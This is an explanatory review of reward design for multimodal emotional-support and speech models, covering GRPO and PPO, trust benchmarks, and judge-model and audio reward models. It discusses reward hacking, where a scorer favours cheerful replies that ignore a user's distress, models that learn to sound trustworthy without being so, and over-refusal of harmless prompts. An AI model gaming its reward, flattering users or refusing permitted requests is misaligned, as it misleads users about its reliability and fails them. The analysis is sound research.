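# Reward design for trustworthy multimodal conversational models

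## Multimodal conversational models, rewards and trustworthiness

A multimodal conversational model is a language model that converses through speech, images or video as well as text. People use such models to ask about a photograph or to talk hands-free with an assistant, and some research systems take in a user's face, voice and words to offer emotional support. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to shape how these models behave. A scoring procedure gives each of the model's replies a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Reward design means deciding what the reward should measure.

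Reward design gets difficult when the aim is trustworthiness, the set of qualities that make it reasonable to rely on a model. Designers cannot measure honesty or good judgment directly from a reply, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that they expect to accompany the quality they want, such as agreement with a reference answer or a high score from another model.

### How sound and pictures reach a language model

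A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. To handle images or sound, developers add an encoder, a neural network already trained to turn them into vectors that describe their content. A smaller network, the projector, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words, so the model can process video much like extra tokens. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) describes this as the typical design for models that take images.

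*Reinforce Trustworthiness in Multimodal Emotional Support System* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiMood, an emotional-support system that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a video clip and passes them through an image encoder. A connecting module combines the results across space and time so that it can register movement as well as still expressions. The system converts the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the recording holds in each of 128 frequency bands over time, and passes it through a separate audio encoder. Another module compresses the earlier conversation from roughly 870 tokens to about 12. The language model receives all of this in one sequence with the user's latest words. Both encoders stay frozen while the projectors learn to connect them to the language model, so the system cannot recover any detail that an encoder discards.

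MultiMood replies in text. The simplest way to make a model speak is to have a separate text-to-speech program read its replies aloud. Other models predict audio tokens, which are short codes for slices of sound, and a decoder network turns them into a waveform. Because these models predict the sound themselves, training can also change their tone and pace, and a reward can depend on how a reply sounds as well as on its wording.

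A user might say, "I'm fine, honestly, it's nothing," in a shaking voice. The words are calm, so a model that receives only the transcript would reasonably accept them and move on. If the audio encoder preserves the tremor, the model has reason to ask whether something has happened. The tremor does not prove distress, since voices also shake from cold or laughter.

Le and colleagues measured how much audio and video help a model recognize emotions on MESC, a collection of 1,019 dialogues with text, audio and video. Their best model identified the client's emotion correctly 58.6% of the time, choosing among seven emotions. Accuracy fell to 54.2% without audio and 52.0% without video. Removing the conversation history reduced it further, to 45.2%. The dialogues come from the television drama *In Treatment*, where actors make their feelings clear for the camera, so the results may not apply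 to real people who are trying to hide how they feel.

### How a reward changes a model

Developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before using any reward. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example replies token by token. Le and colleagues used the therapist's lines from the drama as the examples. SFT gives the model good replies to imitate, but doesn't show it how bad its own mistakes are. Reinforcement learning provides that information by scoring replies the model has produced.

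Researchers call the model in training the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing replies. In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and generates several replies. These differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws from those probabilities. The scoring procedure gives each reply a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making the tokens of the better replies more probable and those of the worse replies less so. Training repeats this over many prompts.

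"Better" needs a point of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common method, takes it from the group of replies itself. Each reply gets an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the push:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four replies with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean reward of 0.5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.20, so the variance is 0.20 / 4 = 0.05 and the standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.224.

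| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

As Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR Else*, the result depends a little on convention. Some software divides the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four, which gives a standard deviation of 0.258 and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39. Either way, every token in a reply receives the advantage of the whole reply. If reply D is warm and mostly sensible but contains one false sentence, this update reinforces the false sentence along with the rest.

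The formula compares each reply only with the others to the same prompt, so if all four are poor, training still makes the least poor one more likely. If all four score the same, the reward makes none of them more or less likely. The division also removes the original scale, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce exactly the advantages in the table, although gaps that small could easily be noise in the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias toward prompts whose replies vary little in score. One proposed remedy drops the division, but this puts less weight on prompts where nearly every reply failed and a few succeeded, and the model may learn most from those prompts.

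*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning in general. PPO trains an additional network, the value network, to estimate how much reward to expect, and a reply gets a positive advantage if its reward exceeds the estimate. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that GRPO needs much less memory because it does not use a value network.

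PPO also limits each update by clipping, as does standard GRPO. Clipping compares a token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model generated the reply. With a threshold of 0.2, the value Le and colleagues used for PPO, the incentive to favour a token disappears once its probability has risen by 20%. Rane and colleagues caution that clipping removes the incentive from one sample at a time and does not limit how far the model moves over many updates. In their text-only experiments, a small model moved much further within updates under GRPO with two replies per prompt than under PPO, though the runs also differed in other ways.

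Developers restrain the longer journey with a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the model after SFT. The KL term is the average, over replies the policy generates, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model does. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departure. PPO systems commonly subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, notes. In either place the penalty measures distance and nothing else: a drift toward flattery costs as much as an equally large drift toward candour.

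### Trust and trustworthiness

*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes trust, which is a user's attitude towards a language model, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the model itself. The two can differ in practice. A person may rely on a warm, fluent model that invents facts, or may ignore an accurate warning from a model that sounds stiff.

The difference matters for measurement because attitudes are much easier to collect. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents PT-LLM-8, a questionnaire in which people rate the language model they use most on eight dimensions, including truthfulness, privacy and accountability. Such a scale is useful for studying users but would be risky as a training target, because a model could raise its ratings either by becoming more reliable or by merely sounding more reliable, and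 the ratings alone would not show which.

Designers of emotional-support models borrow from medicine, which has studied trust for longer. Le and colleagues draw on two lines of research on patients and clinicians. In one, Crits-Christoph and colleagues separate trust from the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and therapist, and link trust to patients' willingness to share private information. They measure trust by asking patients to rate statements such as "I trust my doctor/therapist" on a seven-point scale, and report lower trust among Black patients. In the other, Richmond and colleagues divide trust in doctors into competence, fidelity, honesty, communication and confidentiality, and note that low trust can delay care.

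Fidelity, or putting the patient's interests first, is the most valuable of these ideas for a conversational model, because a reply can be polite, private and factually correct while serving the user badly. But the clinical work measures how patients regard a human professional, who has duties and can lose a licence, so questionnaire results cannot by themselves justify applying its categories to software. Le and colleagues combined these categories with technical criteria and ideas about emotional intelligence to form their own seven dimensions.

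### The dimensions in TrustLLM and MultiTrust

*Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) compiled 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness from the research literature and found no clear consensus. Later work nevertheless takes much of its vocabulary from two 2024 benchmarks, although the models tested on them are now old.

In *TrustLLM*, a study of text-only models, Sun, Huang and colleagues reviewed 600 papers and chose eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They define truthfulness as accurate representation of information, facts and results. Safety includes avoiding unsafe or illegal output and keeping the conversation healthy, and robustness means performing steadily on noisy or unfamiliar inputs. They judged machine ethics nearly infeasible to define without a comprehensive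 ethical theory, and split it into moral judgment, moral action and awareness, which includes recognising human emotions. They tested 16 models on six of the eight dimensions, omitting transparency and accountability, which they considered too hard to benchmark.

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to models that take images. It keeps five dimensions (truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy) and tests 21 models on 32 tasks. Its labels do not always match TrustLLM's. MultiTrust counts deliberate attacks on an image or a text under robustness, whereas TrustLLM reserves robustness for ordinary use and places resistance to malicious attack under safety.

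MultiTrust's more original test pairs images with questions that do not need them. Even irrelevant images made models more likely to disclose private information in text and to reveal ideological and cultural biases. A language model that behaves well on text alone could therefore behave less well once it can process images, which is a reason for caution when using evidence from text-only training in place of multimodal evidence. MultiTrust's tasks use images and text, so they do not cover speech or vocal cues such as hesitations and tremors.

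The same group's 2025 extension, MultiTrust-X, covered 30 models and also compared eight methods of making models more trustworthy. None of the methods improved every dimension. Those against hallucination, the invention of facts or objects, did little for safety, and training on examples of refusal tended to make models less helpful. Rewarding one dimension therefore may not improve the others. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a successor to TrustLLM that includes vision-language models. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, they warn that a high score does not make a model trustworthy in all contexts.

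### Facts and judgments

For reward design, the most useful way to sort these dimensions is by what scoring them requires. Some parts of each dimension can be checked against a record, while others need a person or a model to judge them.

| Dimension | What a record can settle | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether an answer matches a known fact, or an object appears in the picture | Whether a selective but accurate reply misleads |
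| Robustness | Whether the answer survives typing errors or an irrelevant image | Which changes in the input ought to change the answer |
| Privacy | Whether a reply contains a specific private address | Whether sharing a detail suits the setting |
| Fairness | Whether salary predictions differ by sex or race | Whether a difference is unjust |
| Safety | Whether the model refused | Whether refusing was right |
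| Machine ethics | Whether a choice agrees with a labelled answer | Whether the label is correct |
| Empathy and fidelity | Very little | Whether the reply suits this person and serves their interests |

The left-hand column covers less than one might expect from the number of benchmarks. MultiTrust marks only eight of its 32 tasks as scored purely by rules, such as matching an answer to a key. GPT-4 or another classifier does some or all of the scoring for the rest, including all six safety tasks.

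Even an exact count also needs interpretation. Software can detect refusals fairly easily, but TrustLLM treats a high refusal rate as good when prompts are harmful and bad when they are harmless, so someone had to sort the prompts first. TrustLLM's *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* reports that Llama2-7b refused 57% of harmless prompts. A reward that simply counted refusals would have favoured that behaviour.

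In emotional dialogue, the supposed facts are often judgments too. GPT-3.5 produced the first emotion labels for MESC, and experts then refined them. A recording can capture a shaking voice, but labellers have to infer that the speaker was afraid. A model rewarded for matching their labels learns to reproduce their inferences.

### From a wanted quality to a changed reply

Reward design thus forms a chain. It starts with a quality that designers want, passes through a proxy they can measure and a reward they compute from it, and ends in changed behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\*, which nobody observes directly, and the reward used in training as r̃. For a prompt x and a reply y, they define the proxy gap as

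Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

A constant gap would do no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The gap does harm when it varies enough between replies that a worse reply gets a higher reward than a better one.

The shaking voice shows how this can happen. Suppose the designers want a model that responds well to distress. They can introduce an error by choosing comforting language as the proxy, since some distressed people need a question or a plain fact more than comfort. They can introduce another when they turn the proxy into a number. Wang and colleagues observe that every common source of reward loses information: a reward model trained on human preferences combines many values into one score, a judge model passes on its blind spots, and an automatic check of the final answer doesn't assess how the model reached it. Here the most likely loss is the tone of voice, because a scorer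 that reads only the transcript would treat "I'm fine, honestly, it's nothing" as a calm remark.

Suppose that scorer assigns the four rewards in the earlier example. Reply D, a cheerful "Glad to hear it!", gets 0.8. Reply A, which gently mentions the user's voice and asks what happened, gets 0.2 for doubting a user who has just said that all is well. GRPO gives the cheerful reply an advantage of +1.34 and the attentive one −1.34, so the update makes the model less likely to mention what it heard. This can happen even if the encoder captured the tremor perfectly. Over many such prompts, the average reward rises while the model gets worse at what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The KL penalty can slow this change, but it doesn't measure whether the change is in the right direction.

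## Rewards scored by a judge model

When a reply's quality can't be checked against a record, a designer can have another language model, called a judge model, grade the reply against a written description of a good one. The judge receives these criteria, the reply and sometimes the conversation, and its score becomes the reward. Judges cost far less than human raters, which matters when training needs hundreds of thousands of grades, and they can score qualities such as empathy that have no answer key. The written criteria and the evidence the judge receives limit how good the reward can be.

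### How MultiMood computes its reward

The emotional-support system MultiMood is a clear example because its designers published the criteria, formulas and scores. Le and colleagues trained it on seasons one to three of *In Treatment*, which the MESC collection divides into 28,762 utterances. *Towards Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation Systems* (2024), which introduced the collection, sorts the material into 15 scenarios and labels the therapist's lines with ten strategies, including open questions, restatement and interpretation. Experts at the Shanghai Mental Health Centre checked the performances against real therapy, according to *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025), which also used MESC for training. This gives the lines some professional standing, but scriptwriters wrote them for an audience, and there are no real patient outcomes to show whether they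 help.

At each turn, MultiMood predicts the client's emotion, the emotion the therapist should show and a strategy, then writes the reply. Its 99.3% accuracy on the therapist's emotion is less impressive because about 90% of those labels are "neutral". Le and colleagues found that the replies sometimes lacked natural flow and trustworthiness after supervised fine-tuning, so they wrote seven criteria and turned to reinforcement learning.

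| Dimension | What the definition asks for |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accurate information, facts and results |
| Safety | Healthy conversation that supports well-being and avoids harm, distress and triggers |
| Fairness | Impartiality, attention to several perspectives, and a positive tone that points toward action |
| Privacy | Protection of the user's autonomy, identity and data |
| Empathy | Open, honest sympathy when things are bad and approval when they are good |
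| Reliability | Replies that build understanding and connection and offer encouragement or comfort |
| Ethical guidance | Responsible guidance on emotional health, without manipulation or harm |

Several of these definitions reward a pleasant manner rather than the quality they name. Fairness includes a positive tone. Reliability means encouragement and comfort rather than its usual sense of working consistently. A doctor who has to tell a patient that a tumour has spread would struggle to earn full marks for safety, because the news will cause distress. Le and colleagues list the clinical idea of fidelity as a source for their empathy dimension, but their definition mentions sympathy and approval and leaves out the patient's interests. They dropped robustness and transparency as less critical for emotional support.

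GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applies the criteria one sentence at a time. For a reply y with n sentences y₁ to yₙ, the trust reward is

r_trust(y) = scale( (1/n) × Σ GPT-4o_trust(yᵢ) )

where "scale" maps the average onto the range from 0 to 1. The formula contains a single trust score per sentence, so the seven dimensions have already collapsed into one number by this point.

When the reward is an average over sentences, a model can raise it by adding good sentences without fixing a bad one. Suppose GPT-4o marks out of ten and gives a three-sentence reply 9, 9 and 3, because the last sentence is bad advice. The average is 7. If the model being trained adds another kind sentence worth 9, the average rises to 7.5, though the bad advice remains. Scoring sentences separately can also miss a contradiction between them. "You did nothing wrong" and "Next time, call the ambulance sooner" are each acceptable,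 but together they may hurt the user.

A larger problem is that the formula, as written, gives GPT-4o only a sentence of the reply, without the client's words, face or voice. The prompt used in training may have included more than the formula shows, but the prompt published for the later evaluation has the table of dimensions and the replies, with no place for what the client said. Without that context, a judge has no reason to mark down "Glad to hear it!" as an answer to the user with the shaking voice. It also couldn't check whether "You sound frightened" was true, because that depends on how the user sounded.

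The other half of the reward compares the reply with y\*, the line that the therapist speaks at that point in the script:

r_sim(y, y\*) = scale( sim_C + 0.3 × sim_s + sim_d )

All three terms come from BGE-M3, a model that turns text into vectors. The dense similarity, sim_d, compares one vector for each whole reply. The sparse similarity, sim_s, rewards shared words and gives more weight to informative ones. The term sim_C uses a method named ColBERT, which matches each token in one text with its closest counterpart in the other. The final reward is the equal average:

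r = ½ × (r_trust + r_sim)

The similarity score is crude, since a good reply can look nothing like the scripted one, and two sentences that differ only by a "not" can have similar vectors. But unlike the trust score as written, it brings some of the situation into the reward, because the scriptwriters wrote the reference line knowing what the client had just said and how the actor would say it.

Reward components with equal weights can still influence training unequally. GRPO, the method behind MultiMood's main results, compares replies to the same prompt, so the component that varies more among those replies has more effect on which ones training favours. In the invented example below, the trust scores are close together and the similarity scores are spread out.

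| Reply | Trust | Similarity | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Reply D has the highest trust score but gets the lowest reward. Le and colleagues do not report how widely their two components varied, so nobody outside the project can tell which one had more influence.

For GRPO, Le and colleagues sampled four replies per prompt and set the KL coefficient to 1.12. They also tried PPO with a separate reward model, trained on pairs of replies in which the therapist's scripted line was preferred and a machine-written reply with a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 was rejected. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that a reply shares with the reference. This method does not use the seven dimensions. The finished GRPO model's replies average about 0.18 on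 ROUGE-L, so many of them would qualify as rejected examples. The paper reports PPO results only for a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, because the team lacked the computing power to apply PPO to their 3-billion-parameter model.

### What MultiMood's results show

Le and colleagues compared three systems: Qwen2-7B as a baseline, MultiMood after supervised fine-tuning, and MultiMood after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They had fine-tuned the baseline on MESC too. Three judge models, all since superseded, scored the replies out of ten. Each cell gives the three systems' scores in the order listed above.

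| Dimension | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 6.0 / 6.2 / 7.0 | 4.9 / 5.0 / 7.2 | 6.1 / 6.2 / 7.3 |
| Safety | 4.2 / 4.3 / 6.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 / 7.0 | 6.0 / 6.6 / 7.8 |
| Fairness | 5.1 / 5.8 / 6.8 | 6.0 / 5.9 / 6.5 | 7.2 / 7.6 / 8.7 |
| Privacy | 8.0 / 7.8 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 8.0 / 8.0 | 7.5 / 7.2 / 9.3 |
| Empathy | 4.2 / 4.3 / 6.2 | 5.6 / 5.9 / 7.8 | 6.0 / 6.1 / 7.5 |
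| Reliability | 4.6 / 4.8 / 6.4 | 7.0 / 7.3 / 7.4 | 6.3 / 6.9 / 7.9 |
| Ethical guidance | 4.3 / 4.9 / 6.3 | 6.0 / 6.0 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 5.9 / 7.5 |
| Average | 5.2 / 5.4 / 6.8 | 6.4 / 6.5 / 7.2 | 6.4 / 6.6 / 8.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning of MultiMood barely beat the baseline, and reinforcement learning brought nearly all of the improvement. GPT-4o's average rose by 1.4 points, but GPT-4o had also supplied the trust reward, so a rise there mainly confirms that training worked on its own terms. Le and colleagues concede that this may introduce bias. They had justified the choice of GPT-4o by its record in labelling data and its robust safety mechanisms. For the safety mechanisms they cite a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*

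Grok-3's scores are better evidence than GPT-4o's because Grok-3 was not used in training. The average score it gave also rose by 1.4 points, so the increase is not specific to GPT-4o. But all three judges used the same definitions, and a model that had learned to sound encouraging would score well with any judge that followed them. The evaluation prompt also names the three systems, including "Multimood(SFT+RL)", so a judge can tell which reply came from the newest system if the replies are in the same order as the names.

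The judge models' scores improved on different criteria. GPT-4o's scores rose most on safety, by 2.0 points, and Grok-3's rose most on privacy, by 2.1 points. Claude's scores did not change on either criterion, and about three quarters of its total gain came from truthfulness and empathy. Reinforcement learning on television scripts seems unlikely to have taught the model anything about privacy. A more likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a reply that reads better overall gets higher marks on every criterion. That would also explain why a judge that wasn't given the client's words rated the replies as more truthful.

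Human raters also preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning. Four graduate students with experience in emotional-support research chose the best of the three replies on five criteria.

| System | Fluency | Identification | Comfort | Suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 22% | 17% | 17% | 22% | 21% |
| MultiMood, SFT | 23% | 30% | 27% | 25% | 21% |
| MultiMood, SFT and reinforcement learning | 55% | 53% | 56% | 53% | 58% |

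These are clear victories, since three equally good systems would each win about a third of the time. The raters agreed fairly well, with kappa ranging from 0.60 to 0.67 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Le and colleagues give no sample size for the final comparison, so the uncertainty around the shares is unknown.

But none of the five criteria is one of the seven dimensions. Raters judged whether a reply was smooth, recognised the user's situation, soothed the user and offered helpful suggestions, and they worked from text without the audio or video. Under "Overall", the guidelines' example of a poor reply is "You should seek professional help or read about coping strategies online," while the good example proposes a calming exercise. The poor reply is curt, but raters who learned from that pair might also mark down a referral that a user in danger needs. The human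 results are solid evidence that reinforcement learning made the replies more comforting and pleasant to read, but the raters did not assess whether the replies became more truthful, private or fair.

One of the examples Le and colleagues chose to illustrate trustworthiness shows the reason for this worry. A client who could not save everyone in a disaster asks, "They're all gonna die?" A fine-tuned comparison model replies, "No, not everyone, but a few people." MultiMood tells the client that it understands the fear and suggests that they work together on ways to cope. Le and colleagues call the first answer "blunt and honest" and prefer the second, partly because it avoids mentioning losses. The comparison model's reply is tactless, but MultiMood's doesn't answer the client's question.

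In another scene, a man grieves for his mother. The comparison model's reply is "She was too sick for you to save her," and MultiMood's is that life is unpredictable. Le and colleagues find the first reply robotic, although it directly addresses the man's guilt and MultiMood's could be given to anyone.

Automatic measures also improved. ROUGE-L rose from 13.5 to 17.9 out of 100, as one would expect from a model rewarded for resembling the script, and accuracy in predicting the therapist's strategy rose from 36.8% to 42.8%. Two older systems still predicted strategy more accurately, at 48% and 49%. Le and colleagues attribute the gap to unbalanced classes and the lack of an external retrieval tool. They also acknowledge that they lacked the resources to fine-tune some of the competing models, which weakens the comparison, and that film and television are no substitute for real treatment.

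A GRPO run rewarded on the similarity score alone would have helped more than any of these measures. Every reported run combined that score with GPT-4o's trust score, so the results don't show whether the trust score contributed anything.

### Giving the judge the user's voice

A judge model that accepts audio can score the whole exchange, but it may still overlook how the words were spoken. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built test recordings in which the words are neutral and only the delivery reveals what the speaker feels. For example, a speaker might say "I just bumped into my ex" in surprise or in sadness, and a good reply to one would be a poor reply to the other. When they used gpt-audio, an OpenAI model, to score replies to these recordings, it often guessed the speaker's state from the words and ignored or invented vocal cues.

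Yang and colleagues split the judging among several models. A speech recogniser transcribes both sides of the conversation. Separate classifiers label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and another model describes the tone of the reply in words such as "reassuring" or "apologetic". A text model, GPT-4.1, uses all of this and a written guideline to give a score from 1 to 5. The classifiers were trained on the same sentences spoken in different styles, so they had to use the sound of the speech, not just the words, to predict the label.

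The guideline is much more specific than MultiMood's definitions. A reply scores 5 if it recognises the user's state and responds to it in both words and voice, 4 if the words are right but the voice adds nothing, and 1 if it gets the state backwards, as with a cheerful response to a sad user. If the classifier labels the shaking voice sad or fearful, "Glad to hear it!" should drop to the bottom of the scale and the attentive question should rise to the top. If it labels the voice neutral, the label doesn't help the judge.

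The guideline also builds in some questionable values. It requires the agent to share a happy user's happiness but has no rule about whether the reply is true, so the judge could give full marks to a reply that endorses a happy user's terrible plan. It also treats recommending something associated with men as a serious error if the user is a woman, and the system infers gender from the voice. In one sample dialogue, the correct response to a woman who asks about gym clothes is to recommend sports bras and leggings. Someone testing for stereotypes might count the same behaviour as a fault.

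Yang and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with people on 200 prompts in each of the four categories. Three experts scored every reply, and the team discarded cases where all three disagreed, which makes agreement look somewhat better than it was. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the experts', where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Judge | All four categories | Emotion only |
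|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio, listening directly | 0.618 | 0.612 |
| Split judge, user's style inferred by ordinary classifiers | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| Split judge, classifiers trained on the same words in different styles | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Split judge, user's true style supplied | 0.776 | 0.760 |

Splitting the work helped, and agreement on emotion fell more than the average when the judge had to infer the user's style. When the judge was given the user's true style but no description of the reply's tone, the correlation was still 0.757. Adding that description raised it by only 0.019, so the judge's agreement with people rests mostly on whether the words suit the user's state. The judge was also too lenient on emotion. Its average emotion scores for three existing speech models ran from 3.5 to 3.7, while the experts gave 2.4 to 2.7. This leniency is harmless to GRPO if it raises every reply's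 score equally, but these averages are not enough to tell whether it does.

*WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to score spoken replies. The model takes a recording of the user, followed by a second of silence and the reply, then generates text reasoning about the content and the sound and gives a score from 1 to 5. It is built on Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts audio.

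The judge model's training data, ChatReward-30K, contains 30,000 short, mostly machine-generated exchanges. GPT-4 wrote three replies to each user line, and speech synthesisers voiced them. A relevant reply in a fitting voice scores 5, a relevant reply with the wrong vocal quality scores 3, and an irrelevant reply scores 1. Five experts then checked and adjusted the text, speech and scores. In a quarter of the exchanges, called implicit, the user gives no instruction about tone, and the right reply depends on cues such as the user crying after criticism from a boss.

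Ji and colleagues used reinforcement learning here to train the judge. For each exchange the judge proposes several scores, and a proposed score p earns

10 × exp( −(p − g)² / 2σ² )

where g is the correct score and σ controls how quickly the reward falls away. With σ = 1, an exact match earns 10 points, an error of one earns about 6.1 and an error of two about 1.4. A near miss thus teaches the judge something, whereas an all-or-nothing reward treats it like the worst possible error. Replacing this curve with an all-or-nothing reward lowered accuracy on real conversations from 80.8% to 70.8%. Removing the written reasoning lowered it to 59.1%.

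On the synthetic test set, WavReward matched the correct score for 97.5% of the exchanges about emotion, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4o-audio. On implicit exchanges, the type closest to the shaking voice, WavReward was correct 74.3% of the time and GPT-4o-audio 53.6%. These recordings were made the same way as the training data, so the 120 conversations that Ji and colleagues recorded between people and two existing speech models are a harder test. WavReward scored 97 of them correctly (80.8%), compared with 57.6% for GPT-4o-audio. However, one of the two speech models gave mostly bad replies and the other mostly good ones, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising which model was speaking.

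Ji and colleagues also showed five experts the competing scores for these conversations and asked which was more reasonable. The experts chose WavReward's scores over GPT-4o-audio's in 77% of comparisons, and over the original Qwen2.5-Omni's in 83%. Ji and colleagues don't report training a dialogue model with WavReward as its reward, so WavReward's value for training is untested.

A scale such as WavReward's also fixes in advance how much tone matters. Sympathetic words in a jolly voice get a 3 because the words are relevant, whether the user is choosing a restaurant or mourning a parent. *EchoChat* (2026) uses a reward model that scores the content from 0 to 5 and separately gives a 0 or 1 for whether the voice fits. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026) argues that no single number can capture whether an empathetic response is appropriate, and introduces a judge that writes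 a description instead.

### Learning from pairs of recordings

Human speech has qualities that are difficult to describe at all, such as the timing of a pause. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, therefore did without written levels and trained a reward model on pairs. It takes the sound and transcript of a conversation over several turns and produces one number, r. The training assumes that the probability of recording A being better than recording B is

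1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two recordings with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a recording that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferred recording in each pair scores higher. Because only the difference matters, the scores can drift upward together, and the average for preferred recordings rose to about 5. Lu and colleagues added a small penalty for scores far from zero, which lowered that average to 0.32.

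The preference labels come from how each pair was constructed, not from listeners' choices. In most of the 11,630 training pairs, the preferred version is a recording of people talking, taken from YouTube, the television comedy *Friends* (via the MELD collection), or a set of studio dialogues. The rejected version is a synthetic voice speaking the same words. In the remaining pairs, both versions are synthetic, but the preferred one has a conversational script with fillers and broken sentences, while the other sounds like written prose. The labels are therefore based on the assumption that human speech is better than synthetic speech and that casual speech is better than formal speech.

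The reward model learned this theory well, picking the designated winner in 96.7% of all test pairs and 96.6% of those comparing human speech with synthetic speech. On the human-synthetic pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the winner 72.6% of the time and GPT-4o Audio 51.1%, barely above chance.

People agreed with the labels less often than the model did. Three annotators listened to each of 75 pairs and agreed with the labels 83.5% of the time, or 76.7% on the 20 pairs drawn at random. The samples are small, but a model that follows the labels more closely than people do has probably learned the labelling rule as well as what people prefer. MultiMood's PPO reward had the same weakness, because it also sorted replies by their source.

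A reward model could spot faint traces of a particular synthesiser and ignore the conversation, so Lu and colleagues tested theirs on three synthesisers absent from its training. It still preferred the human recording in 91% to 98% of pairs. A purpose-built detector of fake audio fell to 38.6% on one of the three, which suggests that the reward model relies on something other than the traces such detectors look for. It could still be responding to a general quality of synthetic speech. Lu and colleagues warn that training might exploit acoustic features of this kind, advise against substituting the reward model for human judgment, and leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

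If someone does use it, the model's voice will likely sound more human, with more breaths and hesitations. Many users would enjoy that, but it would not make the model more honest or improve its judgment, and it might lead people to trust the model more.

SDiaReward and ParaS2S test the judge on different tasks, which may explain why their results also seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues tested a pipeline much like the one Yang and colleagues favour, in which a text model judges from a transcript and a description of the voice, and it scored only 55.4% on the human-against-synthetic pairs. A phrase such as "flat and cheerful" is enough to show that a reply doesn't suit a grieving user, but it can't preserve the small differences in rhythm that separate a person from a good synthesiser. For emotionally sensitive dialogue, it matters more that the judge can tell whether the voice suits the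 user, and a developer can also read the description to see where a bad score came from.

None of these judges takes video as input, so a reward built on them would still miss that a user is crying if the user's voice is steady.

### Training a speech model with a judge that listens

Of the three projects, only ParaS2S reports using its judge to train a dialogue model. The full pipeline was too slow to run during training, so Yang and colleagues used it to score 320,000 replies, 32 for each of 10,000 prompts. They then trained a single model to predict those scores from the two recordings and the guideline. This faster reward model graded the replies of Kimi-Audio, an open speech model, during GRPO training.

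Kimi-Audio needed supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because existing speech models tended to give much the same reply however the user spoke, and GRPO cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the sampled replies. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on synthetic examples of good spoken replies. When they used only five hours of these, the later reinforcement learning brought no improvement. With 20 hours, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning alone on all 100 hours.

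They evaluated the result with their automatic judge and with ten listeners who had not seen the guideline. The listeners heard each user recording with its reply and rated from 1 to 5 how naturally the two fitted together.

| Version of Kimi-Audio | Judge, synthetic users | Listeners, synthetic users | Judge, recorded speakers | Listeners, recorded speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.89 | 2.92 | 1.27 | 2.25 |
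| After SFT | 4.08 | 4.09 | 3.71 | 3.81 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 4.44 | 4.41 | 4.16 | 4.10 |

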